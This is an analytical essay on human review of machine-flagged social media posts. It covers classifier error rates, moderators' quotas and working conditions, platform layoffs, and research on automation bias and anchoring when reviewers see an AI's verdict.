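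That is probably too pessimistic, because the test includes harmless items chosen to look harmful, and ordinary posts would be wrongly flagged less often. A classifier that still caught 80% of violations would have to wrongly flag fewer than about one lawful post in 3,500 before the reviewer from the first example stopped improving accuracy. In that example, the classifier wrongly flagged one in 200. Stronger models may reach that level for some rules sooner than for others, and exact matching against known illegal images probably already has.

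### The violations that never reach the queue

A reviewer who sees only flagged content cannot find the violations the classifier missed. In the first example, the classifier missed 600, so its recall was 80%. The reviewer could at best preserve that figure, but she mistakenly cleared 240 violations, which lowered recall to 72%.

A platform can lower the threshold to catch more violations, but this also flags many more lawful posts. If the classifier then caught 90% of violations and wrongly flagged 3% of lawful posts, the queue would grow by 25,225 flags, of which 300 would be violations. User reports and random samples can also bring in posts that the classifier missed.

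The missed posts also differ from those in the queue. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services. All five tended to miss implicit hate, which relies on codes or stereotypes instead of slurs. They also tended to flag too much counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. A reviewer who sees only the posts such a service flags would see the shopkeeper's complaint but might never see a neighbour's coded insult.

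High accuracy can hide such gaps. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) searched for hate speech among the most reposted English posts on the social network Bluesky from early 2026, and checked GPT-4o's verdicts against 133 posts that people had labelled. The model was right about 97.7% of them, but only three were hateful. It recognised one and missed the other two, each of which had started a viral cascade. Answering "not hateful" every time would have been just as accurate. Three posts are too few to estimate how often the model misses hate speech.

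The choice of classifier can also widen the gap. *Safety-Flag* scores models on their false alarms and misses, weighting each type of error by its severity and by how common harmful content is. When harmful content is rare and both errors count equally, the best-scoring model it tests is OLMo-2-7B, which misses 54% of harmful items. A platform that chose its classifier this way would have a shorter review queue, but more than half of harmful items would never reach its reviewers.

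Tonneau and colleagues found that 20.4% of hateful tweets on Twitter had disappeared after five months. Twitter removed fewer than that, because some users delete their own tweets, and suspended accounts account for only 8.6 points of the total. Twitter had suspended 8.4% of the users who posted hateful tweets and 8.2% of other users. After controlling for features of the tweets and accounts, scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. The difference for hateful tweets was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers found no sign that Twitter prioritized violent hate or tweets with more engagement, but there were too few such tweets to rule out a modest effect.

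These removal rates don't show how reviewers behaved. A tweet may have stayed up because no classifier flagged it, because it waited in a queue, or because a reviewer judged it wrongly. Elon Musk also took over the company during the five months, though the researchers attribute most of the pattern to the earlier moderation team, which stayed in place for about the first month.

### When people and machines make the same mistakes

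*q* must be the share of this classifier's false flags that the reviewer catches. A test on other posts can greatly overstate it. Suppose that half of the 4,985 false flags in the example are on posts that people also tend to misread, and that the reviewer rejects only 20% of those but does as well as before on the other half. She then removes about 2,370 lawful posts instead of 748.

There are reasons to expect reviewers to share some of the machine's errors. Hartmann and colleagues cite research showing that human moderators' stereotypes can pass into the labels that classifiers learn from. On one neighbourhood social network, five widely used moderation algorithms disproportionately flagged posts in which people described their own experiences of racism, and so did human users. Those users were not trained moderators, but the shopkeeper could expect little from a reviewer who shared their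 reaction. Seeing the machine's verdict may also sway a reviewer, and her errors would then follow the machine's even if nothing in its training came from people like her.

Shared origins can also distort tests of the classifier. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to label text written by language models, then compared several hate speech detectors against those labels. OpenAI's own moderation tool did especially well, and the researchers think this is probably because the labels also came from an OpenAI model. If GPT-5-mini and the detector make the same mistake, the test counts it as a correct answer.

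A reviewer adds much more when people and machines make different mistakes. All six models that Levi and colleagues tested marked a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, but the human reviewer did not. The models also recognised a fictional serial killer whom a reviewer had missed. A reviewer who knows the language or the setting is valuable mainly because she doesn't make the classifier's mistakes.

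### What more reviewers would buy

Tonneau and colleagues also simulated how much exposure to hate a larger staff could prevent. In the simulation, a classifier scores every tweet for hatefulness, and the score is weighted by the likes, replies and reposts the tweet receives in its first ten minutes. Moderators review the highest-scoring tweets first. Three moderators review each tweet independently, and each completes 100 reviews an hour, or one every 36 seconds. In an eight-hour shift, a moderator completes 800 reviews, enough for about 267 tweets. The researchers chose these values so that any error would overestimate the workload, since many platforms use a single reviewer.

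The staffing estimate is based on the numbers of moderators that X (formerly Twitter) reported in 2023 and assumes that 31% of their work concerned hate speech. With that staff, review would prevent an average of 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets across six languages. The reductions would be real in English, French and German, but close to zero in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

Preventing 80% of exposure to hateful tweets in all eight languages would take 21,665 moderator positions and cost 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. With one reviewer per tweet and 18 seconds per review, it would take 3,611 positions and cost 1.3%. Preventing most exposure costs about half as much as finding most of the hateful tweets, because 11% of hateful tweets attract 80% of the engagement.

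The researchers conclude that hate persists because of how platforms spend their money, not because of technical limits. For English alone, the 80% target would cost 1.3% of revenue, against a maximum fine of 10% under Britain's Online Safety Act. For German, it would cost about $21 million, less than half the €50 million maximum under the German law then in force. The comparison is weaker for all eight languages together, because the cost exceeds the 6% maximum in the European Union's Digital Services Act. A maximum fine also gives a company a reason to spend only if the company expects to pay close to that amount, and the researchers acknowledge that enforcement has lagged.

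The simulation covers text from a single day and counts only wages. It also ranks tweets partly by the same early engagement it uses to measure success, so it assumes that moderators know in advance which tweets will spread. Most importantly here, it assumes that moderators remove every hateful tweet they review. In the comparison of 423 hateful tweets, only 60% had been marked by at least two of the three annotators. If moderators voting by majority missed the same share, the 24.5% would fall to about 15%.

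The simulation also doesn't count the lawful tweets that moderators would remove by mistake. If three reviewers, each as good as the one in the first example, voted on the top 3.2% of tweets and made their mistakes independently, the share of removals that were correct would rise from 22% for a single reviewer to about 43%. Most removals would still be wrong. The gain would be smaller if the three tended to misread the same tweets.

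## How much time do reviewers get, and under what conditions do they work?

The moderators in that simulation had 36 seconds for each review, or 18 in the cheaper version. Most quotas that real moderators have described are closer to 18 seconds. Platforms rarely disclose handling times, so nearly all the figures come from interviews, many arranged by unions, journalists or campaigners.

### The quotas on record

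The best recent evidence on how quotas affect decisions comes from India. For *To let content be or not be* (2025), Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas interviewed 16 commercial moderators and watched some of them work by screen share. The moderators reviewed posts from the United States, South America, Europe and the Middle East that an algorithm or a user had flagged. According to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025), they routinely received about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, with 15 to 20 seconds for each. Working without breaks would allow about 19 seconds per item.

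Moderators elsewhere report similar numbers. In the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Behind TikTok's boom* (2022), a moderator in Colombia described a daily target of 900 videos and a disciplinary notice for "work avoidance" after he managed only 700 in a shift. Foxglove (2025), a legal campaign group, reports that Meta's moderators in Ghana sometimes have 20 seconds for a video. For *Unveiling*, Gebrekidan (2026) interviewed 11 current and former TikTok workers in London, with support from a branch of the Communication Workers Union. *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020), a New York University report, covers earlier years and draws on interviews with former Facebook moderators, several of whom worked in Dublin for the contractor CPL.

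The seconds in the table are the moderators' own figures where they gave any. Otherwise they are the working time divided by the target, assuming an eight-hour day.

| Platform and place | Period | Content | Target | Seconds per item | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Dublin (contractor) | 2017–18 | Pornography | 600–800 a shift | 30–60 | Barrett |
| Facebook, Dublin (specialist queue) | 2016–18 | Threats and hate speech from former Soviet republics | 60–80 a day, later 350 | 360–480, later 82 | Barrett |
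| TikTok, Colombia | 2022 | Short videos | 900 a day | About 15 | TBIJ |
| Meta, Ghana (contractor) | 2025 | Videos | Not given | Sometimes 20 | Foxglove |
| Several platforms, India | 2025 | Mixed | About 1,500 a shift | 15–20 | University of Queensland |
| TikTok, London | Up to 2025 | Short videos | 1,000 a day, later 172 an hour | 29, later 21 | Gebrekidan |

Any of these numbers could be wrong by a factor of two. The Colombian moderator worked from 6 a.m. to 3 p.m. with two hours of breaks. That would allow 28 seconds for each of his 900 videos, nearly twice the 15 he mentioned. He may have spent some of the difference choosing a rule and waiting for the next video to load.

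The witnesses are also a skewed sample. Some have sued the companies, and Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), a labour rights study based on interviews with 113 moderators and data labellers, describes confidentiality agreements that stop others from speaking. Satisfied moderators have less reason to talk to a campaigner. But grievance alone would not easily explain why workers for different employers in India and London gave figures within a few seconds of each other.

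Facebook disputed the older account, telling Barrett that its contractors did not enforce quotas and encouraged reviewers to take as much time as they needed. But Christopher Gray, one of the Dublin moderators, described "game plans" in which team leaders set the number of items for the day. Both statements could be honest if Facebook set no quota but its contractor did.

### What fits into 20 seconds

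Many images need less time. A reviewer recognises a naked body almost at once, which leaves time to read a short caption and pick a rule from a menu. The shopkeeper's photograph would just about fit into twenty seconds, with ten seconds to read the forty-word caption and ten to look at the picture, choose a rule and press the button.

Suppose instead that the flagged item is one reply in a quarrel between neighbours, written in a regional dialect. If the earlier replies run to 300 words, reading them takes about 75 seconds at the same pace. In 20 seconds the reviewer can read about 80 words, if she reads the dialect as easily as her own language. If she has to look up one word in a translation tool to find out whether it is an insult, she will probably decide without reading the quarrel.

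TikTok's London moderators had to watch each video in full and mostly watched at double speed. At 172 videos an hour, they had an average of 21 seconds for each, enough for 42 seconds of footage if the decision itself took no time. A three-minute video took 90 seconds at double speed, more than four times that average. Watching only the beginning would be risky because, as one moderator told Gebrekidan, some videos start quietly and end in violence.

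UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* draws on a survey of 206 moderators and more than 40 interviews. Many interviewees said they watched videos at double or triple speed, and moderators at one site had to follow two streams at once. A reviewer can still spot a weapon that way, but she is more likely to miss sarcasm, or a speaker who repeats an insult in order to respond to it.

### The cost of two minutes

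In the earlier example, a classifier flagged 7,385 of a million posts. Reviewing them at 20 seconds each takes 41 hours, or about five eight-hour shifts. At two minutes each it takes 246 hours, or about 31 shifts.

TikTok's London moderators earned £23,000 to £25,000 a year. At £24,000 for roughly 1,800 hours of work, the extra 100 seconds costs about 37 pence a flag in wages. Suppose a hurried reviewer rejects 50% of false flags and an unhurried one rejects 85%. The extra 205 hours would then save about 1,745 lawful posts from removal, at seven minutes of work per post. The 50% figure is a guess, and experiments on time pressure give a better idea of how much accuracy reviewers lose when hurried.

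Longer reviews are harder to staff across a whole platform. Facebook's 60 billion posts a month are about two billion a day. If its software flagged the same share as in the example, reviewing the flags would take about 10,300 shifts a day at 20 seconds per flag and 61,500 at two minutes. Its 15,000 reviewers, working five days in seven, could fill about 10,700 shifts a day. The flag rate is invented, so the close match at 20 seconds is a coincidence, but at any flag rate two minutes would take six times the staff.

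Barrett writes that in 2020, users and software were reporting more than three million Facebook items a day. Divided among 10,700 reviewers, that is about 280 each, or about 100 seconds an item, a much slower pace than the 600 to 800 items a shift that Gray described. Perhaps many items went through several reviews, reviewers spent much of the day on other tasks, or some queues moved far more slowly than Gray's. The published numbers aren't enough to separate these explanations.

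### What the scores reward

A moderator with a daily quota gains nothing by spending longer on a difficult post, because it counts the same as an easy one. Chatterjee and colleagues describe one such moderator in India, who needed four steps to reduce a post's visibility but only two to remove a post or end a live stream. She skipped the posts that needed the longer procedure, so accounts impersonating other people often stayed up until another moderator intervened. On some platforms, moderators instead removed posts that they should only have made less visible, because removal took fewer steps.

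*Hard labour conditions of online moderators* (2025), Chatterjee and colleagues' summary of their own study, describes a moderator whose instructions came close to a definition of rubber-stamping. Her software marked suspect words in yellow, and her supervisor told her to "Ensure that none of the highlighted yellow words remained on the profile". The researchers report watching her delete the marked words without considering the context. She would have failed the counterfactual test, and more time would not have helped her, because her instructions gave her no reason to use it. The researchers say moderators under tight deadlines often followed such cues mechanically. Their 16 interviews are enough to show that this happens, but not how often.

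Moderators also have accuracy targets: at least 95% in the Indian study, above 90% at TikTok in London, and 98% as Facebook's general goal for its moderation sites in 2020. At Facebook, accuracy meant agreeing with a quality auditor on both the decision and the reason for it, so a correct removal for the wrong reason counted as an error. Gray once deleted an image of an adult's foot pressing on the chest of a limp baby because he thought the baby was dead. The auditor saw too little evidence of death and marked the decision wrong, and the image went back up.

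Moderators who are scored on how often they agree with an auditor learn to predict the auditor's decision. This usually leads them to the right answer if the auditor judges carefully and independently, but if the auditor tends to accept the automated flag, they score best by confirming it.

Even with a perfect auditor, an accuracy score can favour a reviewer who approves every flag over a careful one, as it did on the queue where 97% of flags were correct. The careful reviewer on that queue would just miss TikTok's 90% target and fall well short of the Indian 95% target, while the colleague who approved everything would pass both. Julius, a former TikTok moderator, told Gebrekidan that three scores in a row below 90% put a worker on a "performance improvement plan", which he described as a way of letting people go. On the queue where only 32.5% of flags were correct, a reviewer who approved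 everything would score far below both targets.

The accuracy scores are also noisy. Clifford Jeudy, who moderated Facebook posts in Tampa for the contractor Cognizant, estimated that two thirds of his "errors" were overturned after he disputed them. If that was typical, an initial score of 94% would rise to 98% after disputes. Gray and another Dublin moderator said CPL let them go because their accuracy had slipped to the mid-90s.

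AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026) reports that a former moderator in Nairobi said disagreeing with automated quality assessments of her work could affect her bonus, shifts and job security. If the grading software shares the weaknesses of the software that raised the flags, a moderator who correctly rejects a false flag could lose points because both systems misread the post. The article doesn't specify whether the two systems are related.

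The standard can also change. A moderator in Colombia told UNI Global Union that the quality standard changed every month. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025), a study based on workshops with 33 moderation professionals, reports that moderators have to memorise complex policies that change often. Chatterjee and colleagues found that moderators cope by reducing the guidelines to a short list of clear violations. This works for obvious cases, but the exceptions are the first thing left out, and the shopkeeper's post is allowed only under an exception.

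### Insecure work

Wagner's criteria and the conditions for effective oversight both require that reviewers can disagree without serious consequences for themselves, but many moderators can't. UNI Global Union reports that productivity bonuses made up as much as half of some moderators' pay. The Colombian moderator could have added a quarter to his base salary by meeting all his targets, but usually earned close to the base. Julius said that in London, someone who scored 0.2% better than a colleague might get a bonus the colleague missed. Nairobi moderators described months "on the bench", when they had no work or pay but their employer expected them to remain available. A freelance moderator in India showed the researchers a message telling the group that anyone unable to meet the targets could leave.

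Outsourcing makes it harder to ask for more time. UNI Global Union says the technology companies largely determine the policies, tools and performance measures, while contractors employ the staff. In 2020 Arun Chandra, then responsible for Facebook's outsourced operations, told Barrett that the company did not direct reviewers' daily work. A moderator who needs two minutes for a thread may have a manager who can't change the target and a client who says it doesn't direct her work. GIZ's *Engineered precarities* (2026), a study for the German development agency, mentions one firm where a worker under strain could still talk to a supervisor about a lighter load. Its researchers worry that workers lose this option when software supervises them.

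Platforms can also move the work elsewhere. TBIJ's *Social media moderators' lives are getting worse* (2025) reports that Meta cancelled its contract with the Kenyan contractor Sama after moderators there went to court, and moved to a Teleperformance operation in Ghana. Mark Graham, director of the labour research unit Fairwork, told TBIJ that being able to move work so easily creates a race to the bottom in wages and conditions. Teleperformance replied that its moderators in Ghana have a wellbeing programme and base pay of more than twice the minimum wage. Meta said its contracts oblige outsourcing companies to provide counselling and to pay above the local industry standard. Neither company's reply, as TBIJ reports it, mentions handling times.

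### Distress, and work in other people's languages

TikTok's London moderators had a quota of 1,000 videos a day, of which about 3%, or some 30, could be graphic. The harm to moderators is well documented. In May 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators, without admitting wrongdoing. Diplomatic Courier's *Ghana Facebook moderators sue Meta over working conditions* reports that more than 140 Kenyan moderators were diagnosed with severe post-traumatic stress disorder.

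The effect of disturbing content on moderators' decisions is less well documented, but several moderators have described changes in how they react to it. A London worker described automatically comparing each disturbing post with a worse one. A moderator in Türkiye told UNI Global Union that after a while they had no reaction to seeing a person eating or a person cutting their own arms. Reviewers who become desensitized in this way may let through material that would have alarmed them in their first week. Others stop paying attention. Barrett cites 2019 interviews in which moderators in Austin, Texas, said that colleagues listened to music or streamed films to notice as little of the work as possible.

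Some measures meant to protect moderators conflict with their performance targets. Software can blur disturbing images, but moderators who had to label details told UNI Global Union that they needed to turn the blurring off, and that their performance scores fell when they used it. TikTok's London staff could attend wellness sessions, but the time didn't count towards the share of the shift they had to spend working.

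Reviewers may also not know the language of the posts they review. In 2020 Facebook's moderators understood more than 50 languages between them, while the platform supported more than 100, and they used the company's translation software for posts they couldn't read. One of TikTok's early London moderators told Gebrekidan that colleagues who knew only Portuguese had used translation tools to review posts in other languages until the company hired native speakers. Valera Zaicev, who worked in Dublin reviewing posts from former Soviet republics, said that CPL's team leaders didn't know the region's slurs or its political tensions.

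Reviewers who know a place still need time to judge posts about it. Aman, a moderator in Kenya who came from Ethiopia's Tigray region, had to judge posts about the war there. He said the system flagged very ambiguous material, where hate speech and news reporting were hard to tell apart. He probably understood these posts better than most reviewers could have, but they slowed him down, which lowered his scores and bonus.

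### What an average hides

An average of 20 seconds per post can include much longer reviews. If four items in five are obvious and take five seconds each, the fifth can have 80 seconds. Many items are obvious, including images that moderators have already removed. Sean Burke, another of the Dublin moderators, said some of the worst images came back hundreds or even thousands of times. Some moderators also had more time per item. Live-stream moderators at TikTok had to watch an entire stream even if it lasted hours, and Zaicev's first target of 60 to 80 items a day gave him six to eight minutes for each. While he worked in Facebook's own building, he could also ask the company's regional experts for advice.

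Moderators with a quota of 1,500 items a day can still judge 300 difficult ones carefully, provided they spend the time they save on easy posts on the hard ones. But Chatterjee and colleagues saw moderators work through the quick items and leave the complex ones outstanding. Targets on slow queues can also rise. When Zaicev's group moved to a building run by CPL, his target rose to 350. He said the quality of the work declined, and that moderators under that kind of pressure typically leave up material that perhaps should come down. Platforms could settle much of the argument by publishing the spread of handling times for each queue instead of denying that quotas exist.

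### The cuts at TikTok and Meta

*Inside content moderation* (2025), from HIIG, a Berlin research institute that studies the internet and society, describes how automation is supposed to do the preliminary work so that people have more time for difficult decisions. It notes that this hope is "not always fulfilled".

Automating the easy posts can leave reviewers with less time for each hard one. Suppose software takes over the easy four fifths of the mixed queue. If the target stays at 20 seconds an item, the time for each hard post falls from 80 seconds to 20. To leave reviewers as much time as before, the platform would have to cut the target to 360 items a shift. It would then save only a fifth of the labour, because the easy posts made up 80% of the items but took 20% of the working time. A platform that dismisses more than a fifth of its reviewers is either giving the rest less time for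 each hard post or leaving some hard cases to the software as well.

TikTok announced in June 2025 that it would increase its British workforce to 3,000. Elton (2026) reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* that the company announced plans that August to lay off hundreds of its London moderators. Gebrekidan counts more than 400 dismissals by November and says the company was shifting work to contractors in Portugal. TikTok presented the cuts as a matter of cost and efficiency. It also says that automated detection accounted for more than 97% of the 188 million videos it removed in the second quarter of 2026. That figure does not show how many removals were right or how long the remaining reviewers have for the videos that reach them.

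TikTok's press office has also argued that automation spares people traumatic work. Gebrekidan calls this a fig leaf, since much of the human work has only moved abroad. Still, moderators don't have to watch the beheadings that software removes on its own. Her interviewees said that automated moderation was already letting large amounts of graphic material through, but they spoke before the layoffs and so couldn't describe their effects.

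In November 2026 the Guardian published complaints from Meta employees about the company's move to AI moderation. According to bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), they described "skeleton teams" after layoffs had cut some groups by half or two thirds. They said the automated tools struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and removed legitimate posts. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, adds that one employee repeatedly tried to reach certain teams and found the company had disbanded them. The group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. Some of that rise may be because more people now report takedowns to the group.

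Meta denied any political bias and said that users can appeal. It also said its latest tests show that the newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people, on average, when they enforce the rules against violating content, and find 10% more violations. The employees and the company could both be right, because an average can improve while decisions in smaller languages get worse. The comparison also depends on how long the human reviewers had for each item, which Meta did not give in its statement. If they had 20 seconds, Meta has shown that its software beats hurried reviewers, but not how it would compare with reviewers who had two minutes.

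## How does seeing the machine's verdict change the reviewer's own?

A reviewer given two minutes instead of 20 seconds still sees the post only after the software has marked it as a violation. The screen may show a probability, a highlighted word or a paragraph of reasons. Even if it shows none of these, she knows the post was flagged because it is in the queue. If this makes her more likely to agree with the machine, she may confirm a false flag on a post she would have left up had she seen it unmarked.

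Psychologists study this influence by giving people the same kind of task with correct advice, wrong advice or no advice. Hardly any of the experiments involve professional moderators. Many use crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online. Others use doctors, who, like moderators, check one image or case after another for signs of a problem.

### Accepting a wrong verdict

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) traces the concept to aviation research by Mosier and Skitka. Skitka and colleagues (2000) distinguished two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong output, as when a reviewer confirms a false flag. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine gave no signal, as when software marks one scene in a video and the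 reviewer misses a threat in another.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) the clearest on the subject. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on a standard scale, and with each one they saw a grade that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists dropped from 81.3% to 24.8%, and very experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%.

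These are large effects in trained professionals, and the run of correct suggestions at the start resembles what a moderator sees in a queue of mostly good flags. But the gap overstates the harm of wrong advice, because the higher figures include the help that right advice gave. A moderator who mostly chooses between two answers will also be right by luck more often than the radiologists, who had several grades to choose from.

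Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first without help and then, two weeks later, with a program's estimate in view. Overall, the experts were more accurate with the program. But in about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert whose first estimate was on the correct side of a clinically important threshold moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong prediction. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%.

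The 7% figure looks far milder than the radiologists' results, partly because it is a share of all the estimates, including those where the program was right. If the program had been wrong in a fifth of the cases, 7% of all estimates would be 35% of those made with wrong advice. On the other hand, the measure also counts answers that people would have changed after two weeks without any advice. A meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera, which Rosbach and colleagues also cite, found that wrong output from clinical software raised the risk of a wrong judgment by 26%.

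Other trials with health professionals found similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 professionals, in which correct advice helped greatly and wrong advice made them much less accurate than they were alone. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports a randomised trial in which physicians showed the same bias when they consulted a strong language model. The first review adds that people defer more as the output becomes harder to check. This is a problem for reviewers of account bans, where a risk score may rest on hundreds of signals that nobody can check in the time available.

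### Starting from the machine's score

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. Someone with automation bias skips the checking. Someone who anchors does check, but starts from the machine's answer and doesn't move far enough away from it. Researchers often measure this with the weight of advice:

*w* = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

Here *I* is a person's initial estimate, *A* is the advice and *F* is the final estimate. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it completely.

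Suppose a reviewer would rate the shopkeeper's post 30 on her own, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 100 (a clear violation), and removes anything above 50. The screen shows a machine score of 80. If she gives that score and her own rating equal weight, her final rating is 55 and she removes the post. With the same weighting, she will remove any post the machine scores at 80 that she would have rated above 20 on her own. She has thought about each post, and a log of her decisions would show nothing unusual.

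According to Rosbach and colleagues, people move on average only about 30% of the way towards advice. That would put the shopkeeper's post at 45 and keep it online. General practitioners in a study of cancer risk moved about 54% of the way. In the tumour experiment, experts gave the program's estimate nearly as much weight as their own earlier one.

Moving halfway toward advice is generally rational if the advice is honest and independent of one's own view. A classifier's score may not be independent, because platforms train classifiers on their reviewers' past decisions. A reviewer who averages her view with the score may be counting the same mistaken habit twice.

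Anchoring on labels can be stronger than these averages suggest. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara had five crowd workers label each of 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination. Majorities of workers who had no help chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4, a language model from 2023, proposed for the same excerpts. When other groups saw the proposals, their majorities chose 81% to 87% of them. Telling workers that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference.

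The form of the suggestion mattered more for unanimity. All five workers agreed with the model on 8% of its labels when they worked unaided, and on 38% when the proposed labels were highlighted in advance. The suggestions also changed how common a reason for vaccination appeared to be. Unaided workers found four instances of "basing decisions on data", making it one of the rarest reasons they found, while workers who saw the suggestions found 19.

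The workers failed simple comprehension checks about as often with suggestions as without, so they don't seem to have stopped paying attention. The labels were open to interpretation, and some of the shift may have come from workers seeing a reading in the suggestions that they then found reasonable. In this respect the task is much closer to judging an insult than to recognising nudity. Moderators have more training than crowd workers and know their platform's manual, so they might hold to their own readings more firmly. Still, the result is a reason to distrust agreement between reviewers who have all seen the same flag. An appeal reviewer who knows the first verdict may be swayed by it, as the first reviewer may have been by the flag.

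People are probably easiest to sway when no fact settles the question. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants chose three of five job candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, two of them white and two of another race. When the AI's recommendations favoured one race, participants tended to favour it too. A reviewer who finds a borderline joke as defensible as it is objectionable is in much the same position, so even a slight influence from the flag may decide the case.

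### The extra work of disagreeing

Rejecting a flag can also take more effort than confirming it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 crowd workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. Half the workers only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the right one.

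The workers with the extra step made fewer corrections and missed more errors. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse, at 68% against 66% for the others. In the terms used for flags, the extra step lowered *q* and raised *c*. A platform that measured only accuracy would not notice the problem. For moderators, the extra work may fall on either agreeing or disagreeing with a flag. In India, removing a post took fewer steps than making it less visible.

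A moderator who isn't sure about a post can pass it to a colleague, but seeing the machine's verdict may make her less likely to do so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people with AI advice withheld judgment less often than people without it, even when the advice was wrong. Paying them for correct answers made them more willing to override the advice, and so more accurate, but they were still less willing to say "I don't know" than people who had no advice. If moderators behave the same way, a platform that relies on them to escalate hard cases will receive fewer of these if it shows a verdict with every post.

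Money and responsibility don't reliably make people check more. Beck and colleagues offered half of their workers a bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10% and found no consistent effect, though the bonus was small (£0.75) and the task may have been hard. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake showed a trend toward following wrong advice more often than the others, but this was not a firm finding. Deferring to the machine can feel safer when a mistake has serious consequences, especially for a moderator who loses points whenever she departs from the expected answer.

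### Mistakes that hardly ever come up

Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people become much more likely to miss the target of a visual search when it is rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that later studies found this low-prevalence effect in trained radiologists and American airport screeners, and that it is hard to reduce. Caruso, Fox and colleagues note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026) that targets turn up well under 1% of the time in cancer screening and baggage checks. *The message matters* cites estimates that initial screening misses 20% to 40% of breast cancers, and research that names rarity as one cause.

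Whether violations or false flags are rare in a review queue depends on its precision, the share of flags that are correct. Tonneau and colleagues' ranking of tweets would have given moderators about 22 to read for each hateful one. Violations are rare in a queue like that, and a reviewer would tend to let them through. When 97% of flags are correct, false flags are rare, and a reviewer would tend to confirm them.

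In the earlier example of such a queue, the reviewer caught about 25 of the 30 false flags in every thousand but was right only 89.9% of the time. Suppose that after some weeks of nearly perfect flags she becomes reluctant to reject anything, and now rejects 60% of the false flags and 3% of the correct ones. These percentages are invented, but the low-prevalence effect predicts a change in this direction. She now catches 18 false flags, wrongly rejects 29 correct ones instead of 97, and is right 95.9% of the time. Her score is now above the Indian moderators' 95% target, but seven more lawful posts come down for every thousand flags. Improving a classifier may therefore make reviewers worse at catching its remaining errors.

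The effect may sometimes reverse. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of experts and novices judging blood cells, describes a finding by Levari and colleagues that people began to count more things as targets when real ones became scarce. A reviewer affected in this way would start to see mistakes in correct flags. Which effect appears can depend on whether people learn after each item if they were right. Moderators get such feedback mainly from audits of some of their decisions, so they fall somewhere between the experiments' feedback and no-feedback conditions. Most of this work also concerns finding an object in a picture, so it seems safer to apply it to a weapon in the corner of a video than to a sarcastic reply.

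### Short deadlines and long shifts

Rosbach and colleagues found some evidence that reviewers lean on the machine more when hurried. Their experts judged half of the images under a time limit. When rushed, they gave the program's estimate more weight and their mistakes were further from the truth, though they did not overturn correct judgments more often. But the program also made up for some of the accuracy that the experts lost by hurrying when they worked alone, so a rushed reviewer may well do better with a good classifier than without one.

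Other experiments disagree about whether having more time makes people follow an AI more or less. Rastogi and colleagues (2022) found that people predicting students' performance stayed closer to an AI's suggestion when they had less time. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, cites an experiment in which people accepted the AI's recommendation more readily when they had more time.

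The order of events may explain the difference. In the second experiment, people had already decided before they saw the advice, so extra time let them think about the advice, whereas a moderator usually gets the flag first and can use extra time to think about the post. The order also affected speed in another experiment that the same paper cites. Under time pressure, people who saw the AI's recommendation before deciding answered faster than those who saw it afterwards, and about as accurately. A platform with a large backlog therefore has a good reason to keep showing the verdict first.

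Slower reviewers seem to overrule the machine more often, both when it is wrong and when it is right. In *Raising the Stakes*, longer deliberation was associated with rejecting more wrong advice, but also more right advice. Beck and colleagues found that workers who took longer caught more errors, but also changed more figures that were right. Neither result shows that taking longer caused the difference, since distrust of the machine may lead people both to take longer and to overrule it.

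The earlier estimate that two-minute reviews require about seven minutes of extra work for each lawful post saved was based on hurrying cutting the share of false flags a reviewer rejects from 85% to 50%. The experiments don't support so large a drop for every kind of post. If hurrying lowers the share only to 75%, the extra 205 hours save about 500 posts, at 25 minutes each. But the tumour experts could see a whole image at a glance, while a reviewer with no time to read the thread behind a flagged reply can't see the evidence. For such posts, the share may fall below 50%.

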